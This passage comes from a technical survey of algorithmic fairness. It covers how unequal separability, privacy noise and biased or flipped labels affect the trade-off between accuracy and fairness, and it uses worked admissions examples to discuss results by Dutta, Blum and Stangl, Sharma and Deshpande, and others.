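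Noise that is the same for everyone can also change the gap between groups, as Khani and Liang found for numerical predictions. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (Nichani, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies noise added to protect privacy. Adding noise with variance η² changes separability to d² / (8(σ² + η²)), so a group with a smaller variance loses a larger share of its separability. In one of the paper's examples, the class means are 16.5 apart with a standard deviation of 2.43 in one group, and 3.3 apart with a standard deviation of 0.55 in the other. The formula gives lowest possible error rates of 0.03 and 0.13 per cent. Adding noise with a variance of 1 raises them to 0.08 and 7.4 per cent.

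The same noise can also narrow a gap between groups. In another of their examples, the best error rate is 18 per cent in one group and almost zero in the other, which has a much smaller variance. Nichani and colleagues found in simulations that some added noise reduced unfairness at the same accuracy, which they call "free fairness". But in this example, the groups become equally separable only when the noise variance reaches about 2, and the best error rate is then 20 per cent in both. Almost all of the improvement in fairness comes from worse predictions for the group that had accurate ones.

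### Equal separability with unequal errors

Theorem 1 concerns exponents, but two groups can have equal exponents and different error rates. Suppose that in group A, failures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while passes have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. In group B, the means are the same but the standard deviations are swapped. The groups are mirror images, so they have the same Chernoff information and the same best overall error rate, about 15 per cent. But the most accurate classifier misses 21 per cent of passes in group A and only 8 per cent in group B.

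Different pass rates have a similar effect. Suppose scores in both groups have a mean of 0 for students who would fail and 4 for those who would pass, with a variance of 1, so that separability is 2 in each group. Half of group A would pass, but only a fifth of group B. Because failures are more common in group B, its most accurate threshold rises from 2 to about 2.35. The college then misses 4.9 per cent of the students in group B who would pass, compared with 2.3 per cent in group A.

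Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, worked out the exact conditions for normally distributed scores. The most accurate classifier satisfies equal opportunity, however the college weighs the two kinds of error, if and only if three quantities are the same in both groups:

- the distance between the means of passes and failures, divided by the standard deviation of the passes;
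- the ratio of the two standard deviations;
- the ratio of passes to failures.

Groups in real data usually succeed at different rates, so accuracy and equal opportunity would usually conflict to some extent even if the college measured everyone equally well.

### "Ideal" data and true data

Dutta and colleagues argue that the conflict disappears if one measures accuracy on the right data. In their Theorem 2, the college keeps the most accurate classifier for group A and lowers group B's bar until the two groups' exponents for missed passes are equal. They prove that there are always alternative distributions for group B, which they call ideal distributions, that are as separable as group A's data and on which the fair rule is the most accurate rule.

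The proof constructs such a pair. It leaves the distribution of passes unchanged and replaces the distribution of failures with

P̃₀(x) ∝ P₀(x)¹⁻ʷ P₁(x)ʷ,

where w is a negative number. In the original example this keeps the variance at 1 and moves the mean of the failures from 1 to 1 + 3w. Setting w to −1/3 moves it to 0, so that group B's ideal data are identical to group A's actual data. A bar of 2 is then the most accurate for both groups, with an error rate of 2.3 per cent in each.

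Dutta and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal data instead of data that reflect bias. The theorem does not support this on its own, because it proves only that such distributions exist. Many unfair or inaccurate rules would also look good on data invented to suit them. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that more than one pair of distributions can meet their conditions, and they suggest choosing the pair closest to the observed data by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much distributions differ. Sharma and colleagues point out that nobody knows an efficient way to solve this problem in general. Even a solution would not be evidence of what group B's true scores looked like.

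The noisy version of the example shows how wrong the ideal data can be. Without the extra noise, group B's scores would have means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The construction in Theorem 2 instead leaves the standard deviation at 4/3 and moves the mean of the failures to −1.33. The result is as separable as group A's data and meets the exact conditions of Sharma and colleagues for a fair classifier, but it makes the failing students look weaker than they are and keeps all the noise.

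The recommendation is harder to defend if the labels are assumed to be correct. If the college lowers group B's bar to equalise missed passes, it accepts 15.9 per cent of the group B applicants who will fail, and under this assumption their failures are real. Reporting the 2.3 per cent from the ideal data would not help any of them. The case for using other data is stronger if the labels are wrong, because some of the apparent failures may then be successes.

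Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to the assumption itself. They argue that if lenders have wrongly recorded Black applicants as likely defaulters, accuracy on those records partly measures past unfairness, so a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is partly one between fairness and unfairness. They accuse Dutta and colleagues of contradicting themselves by accepting that labels are noisy and then treating them as true. This seems too harsh, since the noise in the model is in the features, which can be noisy even when the labels are correct. But their objection does mean that the results apply only where the college has good reason to trust its labels.

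Dutta and colleagues say that treating the ideal data as representing the construct space also means assuming that the observed data for group A, the most separable group, are as informative as the truth. If new features made group A more separable, they would raise the standard for every group. This accounts for the possibility that the college measures group A imperfectly too, but not for the possibility that the groups would differ in separability even with perfect measurements.

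### When one group is harder to predict

Suppose the college could measure ability perfectly, but more students in group B had jobs or looked after relatives. Whether they passed might then depend more on events after admission. Ability would predict passing less well in group B, so the group's separability would be lower even without measurement error.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to sort out some of the possible causes. They divide a model's expected error in each group into three parts:

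- Noise is the part that remains even for the best possible classifier with the available features.
- Bias is the part that arises because the chosen type of model cannot fit the group's pattern, for example because the model is a straight line and the pattern is a curve. This is the statistical sense of the word and has nothing to do with measurement bias.
- Variance is the part that depends on which people happened to be in the training data.

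The gap between the groups is then

|(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|,

where N, B and V stand for the three parts. For yes-or-no predictions, the variance part can be negative. If a model usually gives the wrong answer for a certain kind of applicant, random changes in the training data will sometimes make it right.

The best possible classifier has no bias or variance, so the whole gap between 2.3 and 6.7 per cent in the worked example comes from a difference in noise. Chen and colleagues prove that when groups differ in noise, a model can have equal expected errors only with more information or additional bias or variance. This result is close to that of Dutta and colleagues, and it holds for the error rates themselves. On this account, most fairness methods offset a difference in noise with a difference in bias or variance, as the college does when it moves group A's bar away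 from the best position.

More training data can reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias, but only new features can reduce noise. The college could therefore train its model on samples of increasing size and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. Chen and colleagues did this in three case studies. When they predicted the ratings in book reviews, the mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Their projections suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented sex might close the gap completely, in which case the gap would not be evidence of unequal separability.

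"Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" used census records on 32,561 Americans to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between men and women in the rate of missed high earners by 40 per cent. But the paper projected that, even with unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain in that rate and 8 points in the false positive rate. The noise was between 10 and 19 per cent for men and between 4 and 7 per cent for women, according to one method of estimating it.

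Men's incomes were harder to predict here, although men are not the disadvantaged group in pay. Part of the reason must be that fewer women had high incomes. Outside executive and managerial jobs, 26 per cent of men but only 9 per cent of women earned more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for all these women would be right 91 per cent of the time. Chernoff information is calculated as if high and low earners were equally common, so it leaves out this effect. When Nichani and colleagues estimated it from six numerical features in the same dataset, they found only a small difference between men and women. Their estimator uses a neural network. In tests with 10,000 examples per class, its estimates were accurate for up to about 20 features and clearly too high beyond 30.

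The overall figures also did not show how badly the model performed for one group of women. Among executives and managers with high incomes, it missed 41 per cent of the women and 16 per cent of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available features may explain more of the variation in managers' pay for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories might help.

In their last case study, they used notes that staff wrote in the first 48 hours to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The model's error differed greatly between Hispanic and Black patients, even though the two groups died at similar rates, 10.3 and 10.9 per cent. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 per cent across five ethnic groups. Some of the gaps narrowed with more training data. Staff might have written less informative notes about some patients,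 or some patients' illnesses might have been less predictable. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

That is the main limitation of this approach for studying measurement bias. Chen and colleagues count inaccurate features, missing features and chance in the outcome itself as noise. Noise is also hard to estimate, and no estimate is guaranteed to be accurate without assumptions about the data. A gap in noise is consistent with poor measurement of one group, but the college needs to compare its measure with a better one to show that measurement is the cause.

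### Collecting more features

A new feature can reduce the conflict whatever the cause of low separability, provided that it carries new information about the outcome. Dutta and colleagues give the exact condition in their Theorem 3. Let X′ be the new feature, and let W₀ and W₁ be the joint distributions of X and X′ among failures and passes in group B. Then

C(W₀, W₁) > C(P₀, P₁) if and only if I(X′; Y | X) > 0 within group B.

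The expression on the right is the conditional mutual information, which is positive if X′ helps to predict the outcome for people who have the same X. A feature that the college could calculate from the scores it already has, such as their average, adds nothing. No new feature can reduce separability with unlimited data, but an extra feature may increase a model's variance when data is limited.

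In the worked example, Dutta and colleagues add a second score for group B, with a mean of 1 for failures and 2 for passes, a variance of 1 and no correlation with the exam score within either class. The squared distances between the class means add, so separability rises from 9/8 to 10/8. The best error rate for group B falls from 6.7 to 5.7 per cent. If the college then equalises the rate of missed passes across the two groups by changing only group B's rule, group B's false positive rate is 12.3 per cent instead of 15.9, and its average error is 7.3 per cent instead of 9.1. This is a useful gain from a weak feature, but the college would need seven such features to make group B as separable as group A.

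It would also have to get them from the people it already measures badly. In *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, Cooper (2020) criticised Dutta and colleagues by name for presenting data collection as a neutral remedy, and Cooper and Abrams later extended the criticism to other work, including Chen and colleagues'. They argue that collecting data is often a form of surveillance, and that American authorities have a long history of watching minorities, from Japanese Americans during the Second World War to Black Lives Matter activists. Collecting extra features only from the disadvantaged group makes its members responsible for fixing the unfairness and leaves the privileged group even less surveilled by comparison. The same question can also be riskier for some people to answer than for others, because transgender people, for instance, risk discrimination when they disclose their gender identity.

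Dutta and colleagues accept that this objection may apply to surveillance of whole populations without consent, but say that their examples are hiring, lending and health care, where people come forward because they want something. A job applicant would like to get past the résumé check to an interview, and a patient in pain would rather have more tests than have a doctor dismiss the complaint. They compare collecting extra features from some people to the Rooney rule in American football, which requires teams to interview minority candidates for coaching jobs. They add that an institution can always collect the extra features from everyone.

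The argument from consent is most convincing when the institution offers a second look to people it would otherwise reject, since they have little to lose by accepting. It is weaker when a bank demands more information from every applicant in one group, because anyone who refuses may lose the loan. Cooper thinks collecting extra data would almost certainly be unfair for mortgages but might be more tolerable in health care, so the two sides disagree more about lending than about medicine. Cooper also raises practical problems, such as the expense or a lack of further features to collect.

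Collecting the feature from everyone shares the burden but helps less with fairness. If the second score is equally informative in both groups, separability rises by 1/8 in each and the difference between them stays at 7/8. Adjusting group B's rule to equalise missed passes then gives that group an average error of 7.8 per cent, down from the original 9.1 per cent. Group A's error also falls, from 2.3 to 2.0 per cent. If the score is more informative for group A, the difference in separability grows.

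Cooper and Abrams suggest that researchers treat surveillance as an explicit constraint and ask how much of it is tolerable for a given gain in fairness. They write that perhaps none is, but that a small set of high-quality features might be acceptable where indiscriminate collection would not be. The formula for separability also supports using fewer, better features, since a single new score with means 2.65 apart would increase separability for group B as much as all seven weak ones.

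## Theory: when a fairness constraint corrects biased labels

The results on separability assume that the college records every outcome correctly. Suppose instead that it records some of group B's successes as failures. The features are just as informative, but a model trained on the records learns to separate recorded successes from recorded failures, which overlap more than the true classes do. Under some conditions, a fairness constraint can correct for this and make the model more accurate.

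### How flipped labels mix the classes

Suppose 1,000 students have scores like group A's in the separability example, where half succeed and a bar of 2 accepts 97.7 per cent of the successes and 2.3 per cent of the failures. If the college records 30 per cent of the successes, at random, as failures, its records contain 350 successes and 650 failures, of whom 150 actually succeeded. The same bar still accepts 97.7 per cent of the recorded successes, but now accepts 24.3 per cent of the recorded failures.

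Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give formulas for errors that depend only on a person's group and true label. Let a be the share of recorded successes that are real, and b the share of recorded failures that are real. Then

recorded true positive rate = a × true positive rate + (1 − a) × false positive rate,

recorded false positive rate = b × false positive rate + (1 − b) × true positive rate.

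Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap between the two rates is multiplied by a + b − 1. In the example, a is 1 and b is 500/650, so the gap falls from 95.4 to 73.4 percentage points.

Chernoff information is also lower in the records than for the true classes, where it is 2. Because 23 per cent of the recorded failures have the same distribution of scores as the successes, the Chernoff information in the records cannot exceed −log 0.23, or about 1.47, however far apart the true classes are. A college that estimated separability from these records might conclude that its test was poor when the problem was in the labels.

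### Successes that go missing or count as failures

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked whether a fairness constraint could correct for biased labels. If it can, even a college that cares only about accuracy has a reason to use one.

In their model, a fraction r of applicants belong to group B, and the data on group A are accurate. Each applicant has a strong or a weak file, and the share of strong files is the same in both groups. In either group, strong applicants succeed with probability 1 − η and weak ones with probability η, where η is below one half. The best classifier therefore accepts strong files and rejects weak ones. What makes a file strong may differ between the groups, so the college can't rely on group A's rule for group B.

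The bias affects only group B. Some of its applicants may be missing from the data, with different probabilities for successes and failures, and the college records each remaining success as a failure with probability ν. These omissions and recording errors happen at random, regardless of the applicant's file. The college has unlimited data and can use a separate classifier for each group.

Suppose that half of group B's 1,000 applicants have strong files, that nobody is missing, and that η and ν are both 0.3.

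| Group B | True successes | True failures | Recorded successes | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong files | 350 | 150 | 245 | 255 |
| Weak files | 150 | 350 | 105 | 395 |

In group B, 70 per cent of the strong applicants succeed, but only 49 per cent are recorded as successes. A model that minimises recorded errors will therefore reject everyone in the group. Measured against the records, this makes 350 errors, compared with 360 for the best classifier. Measured against the true outcomes, it makes 500 errors, compared with 300 for the best classifier.

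Missing successes can have the same effect, because failures then also outnumber successes among strong files. In the models trained in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, however, flipped labels harmed equal opportunity considerably more than a shortage of data on the disadvantaged group did.

### Why equal opportunity helps

Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, which random flips do not change. The best classifier accepts 350 of group B's 500 true successes, or 70 per cent. The recorded successes are a random sample of the true ones, so it accepts 245 of the 350 recorded successes, also 70 per cent. Its true positive rate in group A is 70 per cent too, so it satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data.

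Rejecting all of group B no longer works, because that gives the group a true positive rate of zero. To satisfy the constraint, the college would also have to reject all of group A, and the accurate records for that group show how harmful this would be. Under the constraint, the accurate data on group A therefore influence the decisions about group B.

The model in the college's first fairness check satisfied equal opportunity on the recorded outcomes but not on the true outcomes. This could happen only because the successes recorded as failures had different files from the other successes. If the recording errors had been random, the model would have accepted about 80 per cent of both the misrecorded successes and the others. Sharma and Deshpande point out that when the only bias is the kind Blum and Stangl describe, any classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded outcomes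 also satisfies it on the true outcomes.

It may still be a bad classifier, since rejecting everyone also satisfies equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl prove that the minimum recorded error always comes from using the best classifier, rejecting everyone, or accepting everyone. They show that the college can improve any other fair pair of classifiers until each group's classifier differs from the best one in a single direction, by accepting either too many people or too few. The constraint then makes the difference the same size in both groups. Recorded errors rise or fall in proportion to that size, so they are lowest when the difference is either zero or as large as possible.

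### The recovery inequalities

The best classifier wins this comparison if it meets two conditions. Among all strong applicants, counting both groups together, recorded successes must outnumber recorded failures. Among all weak applicants, recorded failures must outnumber recorded successes. If β₊ and β₋ are the shares of group B's true successes and true failures that remain in the data, the conditions are

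(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0 for strong applicants, and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0 for weak applicants.

The part before the plus sign comes from group A and is always positive. The part in brackets comes from group B and may be negative. A large group A and a low η therefore make recovery easier. If group B makes up at most a quarter of applicants and η is below one third, training with the constraint always recovers the best classifier, even if the college records nearly all of group B's successes as failures.

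The table works through two cases with 4,000 applicants, half of them strong, and nobody missing.

| | r = 0.25, η = 0.3, ν = 0.3 | r = 0.5, η = 0.4, ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for strong applicants | 0.295 | −0.1 |
| Condition for weak applicants | 0.445 | 0.4 |
| Recorded errors, best classifier | 1,260 | 1,700 |
| Recorded errors, rejecting everyone | 1,850 | 1,500 |
| Recorded errors, accepting everyone | 2,150 | 2,500 |

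When r is 0.25, equal opportunity restores the best classifier for both groups. When r is 0.5, only 45 per cent of strong applicants have a recorded success, so the constrained college rejects all 4,000 people and makes 2,000 true errors. Without the constraint, it would have rejected only group B and made 1,800 true errors. The constraint therefore takes away group A's places without admitting anyone from group B.

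Real applicants are not simply strong or weak, so suppose their chances of success range continuously from 0 to 100 per cent, with the same distribution in both groups, and that r = 0.25 and ν = 0.3. Without a constraint, the college accepts applicants from group A if their chance is above 50 per cent, but accepts those from group B only if their true chance is above about 71 per cent. Equal opportunity replaces both thresholds with a single one of 54 per cent. This corrects most of the bias but not all of it, because the new threshold is slightly too strict for both groups.

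### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which flipped labels distort. In the table for group B, the best classifier accepts 150 of the 500 true failures, or 30 per cent, the same rate as in group A. But it accepts 255 of the 650 recorded failures, or 39 per cent. It therefore violates equalized odds on the recorded labels, and the college has to choose a different classifier. If some successes are missing from the records but none are recorded as failures, the false positive rates are accurate and equalized odds works under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

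Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. Blum and Stangl give an example in which files predict success perfectly, half of each group succeeds, and half of group B's successes are missing from the data. The best classifier then accepts half of the group A applicants in the data but only a third of those in group B, so it violates demographic parity. This example does not support their conclusion that demographic parity is also inadequate for flipped labels. Flipping labels doesn't change the applicants' files or remove anyone from the data, so the classifier's acceptance rates stay equal. For flips alone, the conditions that Sharma and Deshpande derive for demographic parity are the same as those for equal opportunity.

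They also state conditions for demographic parity when people are missing, but these conditions seem to be wrong. The proof assumes that the bias leaves acceptance rates unchanged, and the conditions predict recovery in Blum and Stangl's counterexample.

| Can the constraint restore the best classifier? | Successes missing | Successes recorded as failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
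| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes | No |

Each "yes" depends on the recovery inequalities. The ranking also depends on the model's simplicity, and it reverses in some simulations with a known bias.

### Extensions to other kinds of data

Sharma and Deshpande reach Blum and Stangl's result with a more flexible argument. The bias lowers or raises the apparent chance of success for everyone in group B, but it does not change their order. So a college that trusts the records ranks group B's applicants correctly but sets the wrong cutoff for them, and the fairness constraint corrects it. In the model with strong and weak files, nobody's chance of success lies between η and 1 − η, so any cutoff in that range gives the best classifier.

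This argument shows that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient when η is the same for everyone. If the probability of an unexpected outcome varies between applicants but never exceeds some limit δ below one half, the same inequalities with δ in place of η guarantee recovery.

For arbitrary data, Sharma and Deshpande consider a classifier that can decline to decide, with a penalty of δ for declining and 1 for an error. The best such classifier declines whenever the chance of success is between δ and 1 − δ. Under the same inequalities, equal opportunity on the biased data leads to the same decision as this classifier in every case it decides. With δ at 0.3, the guarantee doesn't cover anyone whose chance of success is between 30 and 70 per cent. That group includes all the difficult cases and, at many colleges, could be most of the applicants.

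They also cover colleges that can use only a certain type of model, such as a linear one. The best model of that type must then be robust, meaning that it stays the best when the chances of success change slightly. If ε measures how much change it can withstand and flipped labels are the only bias, their conditions reduce to ν ≤ ε/r. With ε at 0.05 and a fifth of applicants in group B, the conditions hold as long as the college records no more than a quarter of the group's successes as failures.

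### What the theorems assume

All these results assume that the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the true labels. Blum and Stangl ensure this by giving the groups equal success rates and equal η. They acknowledge that equal success rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but point to alleged crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates.

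If the groups succeed at different rates, or if the features predict success less well for one group, the most accurate classifier usually violates equal opportunity even with perfect labels, as in the earlier examples. Enforcing the constraint then makes the classifier less accurate. So the theorems do not cover a college that has both biased labels and noisier features for one group.

The flips must also be unrelated to the applicants' files. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the college records 150 of group B's 500 successes as failures. If all 150 had strong files, the best classifier would accept 200 of the 350 recorded successes, or 57 per cent. If all 150 had weak files, it would accept all 350, or 100 per cent. Neither figure matches the 70 per cent in group A, so equal opportunity would rule out the best classifier in both cases. When the errors affect only weak files, an unconstrained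 model would make the right decisions, so the constraint causes the harm.

These assumptions are hard to check from the records alone, because biased records can look the same as accurate ones.

### Reweighting the records

A college that is willing to assume equal success rates can use that assumption directly. Blum and Stangl suggest giving each recorded success in group B extra weight, so that the ratio of successes to failures matches group A's. If a fraction s of each group truly succeeds, the weight is

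Z = [1 − s(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − s)].

The college can calculate Z without knowing ν, by comparing the recorded success rates of the two groups. When s is 0.5 and ν is 0.3, Z is about 1.86. Weighting by Z makes the 245 recorded successes among group B's strong applicants count as 455, against 255 failures. The 105 recorded successes among its weak applicants count as 195, against 395 failures. A model trained for accuracy on the reweighted data accepts the strong applicants and rejects the weak ones.

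When flipped labels are the only bias, this method always works in their model, whatever the size of group B. It works even with r = 0.5, η = 0.4 and ν = 0.5, the values at which equal opportunity led the college to reject everyone. Z is then 3, so group B's strong applicants have a weighted total of 900 successes and 700 failures.

Reweighting can fail when some labels are wrong and some people are also missing from the data. Blum and Stangl give an example in which a quarter of each group succeeds and applicants' files predict success perfectly. The college records half of group B's successes as failures, and two-thirds of the group's true failures are missing. If group B has 1,200 people, the data then contain 150 recorded successes and 450 recorded failures. A quarter of these records are successes, as in group A, so Z is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. But group B's strong applicants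 now have as many recorded failures as successes, and if the college recorded any more of their successes as failures, the model would reject them all. Equal opportunity would still restore the best classifier if group A were large enough.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, model label bias differently, as the work of someone who tries to label people accurately but has a prejudice. In their model, the true labels satisfy a fairness constraint exactly, and the biased labels are as close to them, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as a given amount of bias allows. If the constraint is demographic parity between two groups, the bias multiplies the odds of a recorded success by the same factor for everyone in a group. The college can reverse it by weighting successes and failures differently in each group. Jiang and Nachum prove that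 training on the weighted records is then equivalent to training on the true labels, although with a somewhat different mix of people.

The college does not know the weights in advance, so it has to find them by trial:

1. Train a model with equal weights and measure how far it is from satisfying the constraint.
2. If the model accepts a group too rarely, give more weight to that group's recorded successes and less to its recorded failures.
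3. Train the model again and repeat until the gap closes.

For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the constraint itself depends on the unknown true labels, so the method becomes an approximation.

Random flips do not fit Jiang and Nachum's theory. In the example with η and ν at 0.3, flips reduce the odds of success to 41 per cent of their true value for strong applicants and 62 per cent for weak ones, so no single weight can restore both. A weight of 1.86 gives estimated success rates of 64 per cent for strong applicants and 33 per cent for weak ones, compared with true rates of 70 and 30 per cent. These estimates fall on the correct side of a 50 per cent threshold for a yes-or-no decision, but they would mislead a college that used them directly, for instance to allocate scholarships.

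Jiang and Nachum tested their method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They changed a random 20 per cent of the training labels to "2" and then adjusted the weights until the model predicted a 2 for 10 per cent of the images.

| Training method | Accuracy on the true test labels |
|---|---|
| Changed labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Changed labels, predictions adjusted after training | 89.79% |
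| Changed labels, constraint during training | 94.05% |
| Changed labels, reweighting | 96.16% |
| True labels | 97.85% |

Reweighting removed most of the damage, even though the errors did not have the form the theory assumes. But the researchers knew that about 10 per cent was the right rate of 2s, and a college has no such figure for how many of its group B students should have succeeded. They also tested the method on five standard fairness datasets, where they could measure errors only against the recorded labels. On census data, for example, reweighting for demographic parity nearly eliminated the gap and raised the error rate from 14.2 to 16.5 per cent. That increase could mean the method had corrected biased labels or had made the predictions worse.

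A more recent method, *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), is also intended to minimise errors on unbiased data when only biased features or labels are available for training. It requires an explicit model of the bias, which can include label bias, measurement bias and the effects of past injustice. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but someone still has to supply them.

### Errors in both directions

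So far, the college's only errors have been to record successes as failures. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) studies labels that are wrong in both directions, at rates that differ between groups. Equal opportunity then loses its main advantage. In the example with η at 0.3, suppose the college reverses 30 per cent of group B's labels, successes and failures alike. Only 70 per cent of the recorded successes are real, so the best classifier's recorded true positive rate is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30, or 58 per cent. Its rate in group A is 70 per cent, so it fails the equal opportunity check.

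The problem is worse when the college must use the same rule for everyone. Wang and colleagues consider two groups that are identical except that one has accurate labels and the other has labels that are wrong at the same rate in both directions. They prove that a classifier whose true positive rates on the recorded labels are exactly equal across the two groups must accept true failures as often as true successes, so it is no better than chance. This is because the recorded true positive rate in the noisy group is an average of the actual true positive rate and the actual false positive rate, and this average can equal the actual true positive rate only if the two rates are the same.

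One of their examples shows who loses. A single rule based on two yes-or-no features applies to 400 people in group A and 600 in group B. People in group A succeed if they have the first feature, while people in group B succeed if they have either feature. Group A's labels are accurate, but a quarter of group B's are wrong.

| | Most accurate on the records | With equal opportunity on the records |
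|---|---|---|
| Rule | Accept people with the first feature | Accept people with the second feature |
| Recorded true positive rate, A and B | 100%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Actual true positive rate, A and B | 100%, 67% | 50%, 67% |
| Correct decisions, A and B | 100%, 83% | 50%, 83% |

The constraint turns an actual gap of 33 percentage points in group A's favour into one of 17 points in group B's favour, by rejecting half of group A's successes and accepting half of its failures. It appears to remove a gap of 50 points, but group B gains nothing overall.

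Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in census data on income, after reversing 30 per cent of the women's labels. Requiring equal true positive rates reduced the gap between men and women from 4.7 to 1.8 percentage points. But the false positive rate rose from 53 to 78 per cent for women and from 47 to 84 per cent for men, whose labels the researchers had not changed. Accuracy fell from 92 to 88 per cent for women and from 80 to 73 per cent for men. The constrained model therefore did little better than accepting everyone, which these figures imply would have been right for 89 per cent of women and 69 per cent of men.

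They also prove that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels generally violates it on the true labels if the groups have different label error rates. The formula in their proof assumes that a model treats a success recorded as a failure like any other recorded failure. This conflicts with Sharma and Deshpande's formula. Theirs seems right for random errors, because nothing in the file of a successful student recorded as a failure would distinguish that student from other successes. The general conclusion holds with either formula.

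If the college knows the error rates, it can correct the training process itself. Let ε₊ be the share of successes that it records as failures, ε₋ the share of failures that it records as successes, and L₁ and L₀ the losses from a prediction when the true label is success or failure. Wang and colleagues replace the usual loss with

[(1 − ε₋)L₁ − ε₊L₀] / (1 − ε₊ − ε₋) for a recorded success, and

[(1 − ε₊)L₀ − ε₋L₁] / (1 − ε₊ − ε₋) for a recorded failure.

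On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. In the earlier example, group B's strong applicants have 245 recorded successes and 255 recorded failures, and 30% of their true successes were recorded as failures. Rejecting a recorded success now adds 1.43 to the loss, and accepting one subtracts 0.43. Accepting a recorded failure adds 1. The total loss is therefore 350 for rejecting all the strong applicants and 150 for accepting them all, which are the true numbers of errors. Unlike the constraint or the weight Z, this correction does not assume that the groups have equal success rates.

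When successes and failures are equally common, their other method, group-weighted peer loss, needs only the sum of the two error rates in each group. It takes the loss on each record and subtracts the loss on a mismatched pair, which combines one person's prediction with another person's label. A model then gains nothing by predicting whichever label is more frequent. The method divides the result by 1 − ε₊ − ε₋ to put the groups on the same scale.

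Both methods also adjust the fairness constraint, using the doubtful formula. With errors in one direction, the best classifier's true positive rate in group B is 70 per cent whether measured against the recorded labels or the true ones, but the formula would lower it to 61 per cent. The methods nevertheless did well in most of the tests, perhaps because much of the benefit comes from the corrected loss. After the researchers added errors to the census labels, training with equalized odds on the uncorrected records left a gap of 8.4 percentage points. The corrected loss reduced it to 1.5 points and peer loss to 1.2. But on 1,000 German credit records, the corrected loss increased the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points.

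These figures come from models that used the true error rates. Wang and colleagues also estimated the rates by training a model on the noisy labels and finding records where its confident predictions disagreed with the labels. The results were often similar. A college that never sees true labels may be unable to check such estimates, and a wrong estimate can do harm. When the researchers applied the methods to the original census labels, without adding any errors, the gap grew from 0.5 to between 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 84 to 77 per cent with the corrected loss and to 81 per cent with peer loss.

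## Experiments that add a known bias to the data

It is hard to tell whether a correction for bias has worked without knowing the true labels. Researchers can test corrections by adding the errors themselves. They take real or simulated data that they treat as correct and set part of it aside for testing. In the rest, they corrupt one group's features or labels, or remove some of its members. They then train models on the corrupted data, with and without fairness interventions, and score them against the uncorrupted labels of the test data. Most studies repeat this with increasing amounts of corruption.

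They can also score the same models against corrupted labels, to find the results the college would have seen. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) presented software for such tests. In one demonstration, the researchers removed examples from one group and then applied an intervention that strips out correlations between group membership and the other features. The intervention seemed to help more as the bias grew when they tested it on the biased data, but it made little difference when they tested it on the original data.

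### Random relabelling and missing people

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) used this design to test the common belief that fairness reduces accuracy. They simulated data in which both groups succeeded at the same rate, then either changed some labels or left some people out. When they changed labels, the fairer models were also more accurate on the original labels. When they left people out, almost every fairness intervention failed. The exception was a model penalized for unequal acceptance rates in a separate, unbiased sample without labels.

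Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) explained why in *How to be fair?*. Relabelling does not change the share of each group that the correct model accepts, so a penalty for unequal acceptance rates pushes the model towards the correct one. When people are missing from the data, the correct model may accept different shares of those who remain, as in Blum and Stangl's example, and the penalty then pushes the model past the correct one. A college could copy the model that still worked, because it has every applicant's file, including those of people whose outcomes it never learned.

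Favier and colleagues also examined Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders's 2012 version of reweighing, which weights the records so that each group's success rate matches the recorded rate for the whole population. Favier and colleagues showed that this multiplies the odds of success for everyone in a group by the same constant, which is exactly the adjustment needed to undo the effect of missing people. Changed labels need a different kind of adjustment, and Favier and colleagues report that reweighing did not correct for them in Wick and colleagues' experiment.

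For example, suppose the groups are the same size, half of each succeeds, and the college records a random 30 per cent of group B's successes as failures. Without an intervention, the thresholds on the chance of success are again 50 per cent for group A and 71 per cent for group B. Reweighing lowers group B's threshold to 60 per cent but raises group A's to about 58, because it matches both groups to the whole population's recorded success rate, which is too low. The weight that Blum and Stangl proposed raises group B's rate to match group A's instead, which puts both thresholds at 50 per cent.

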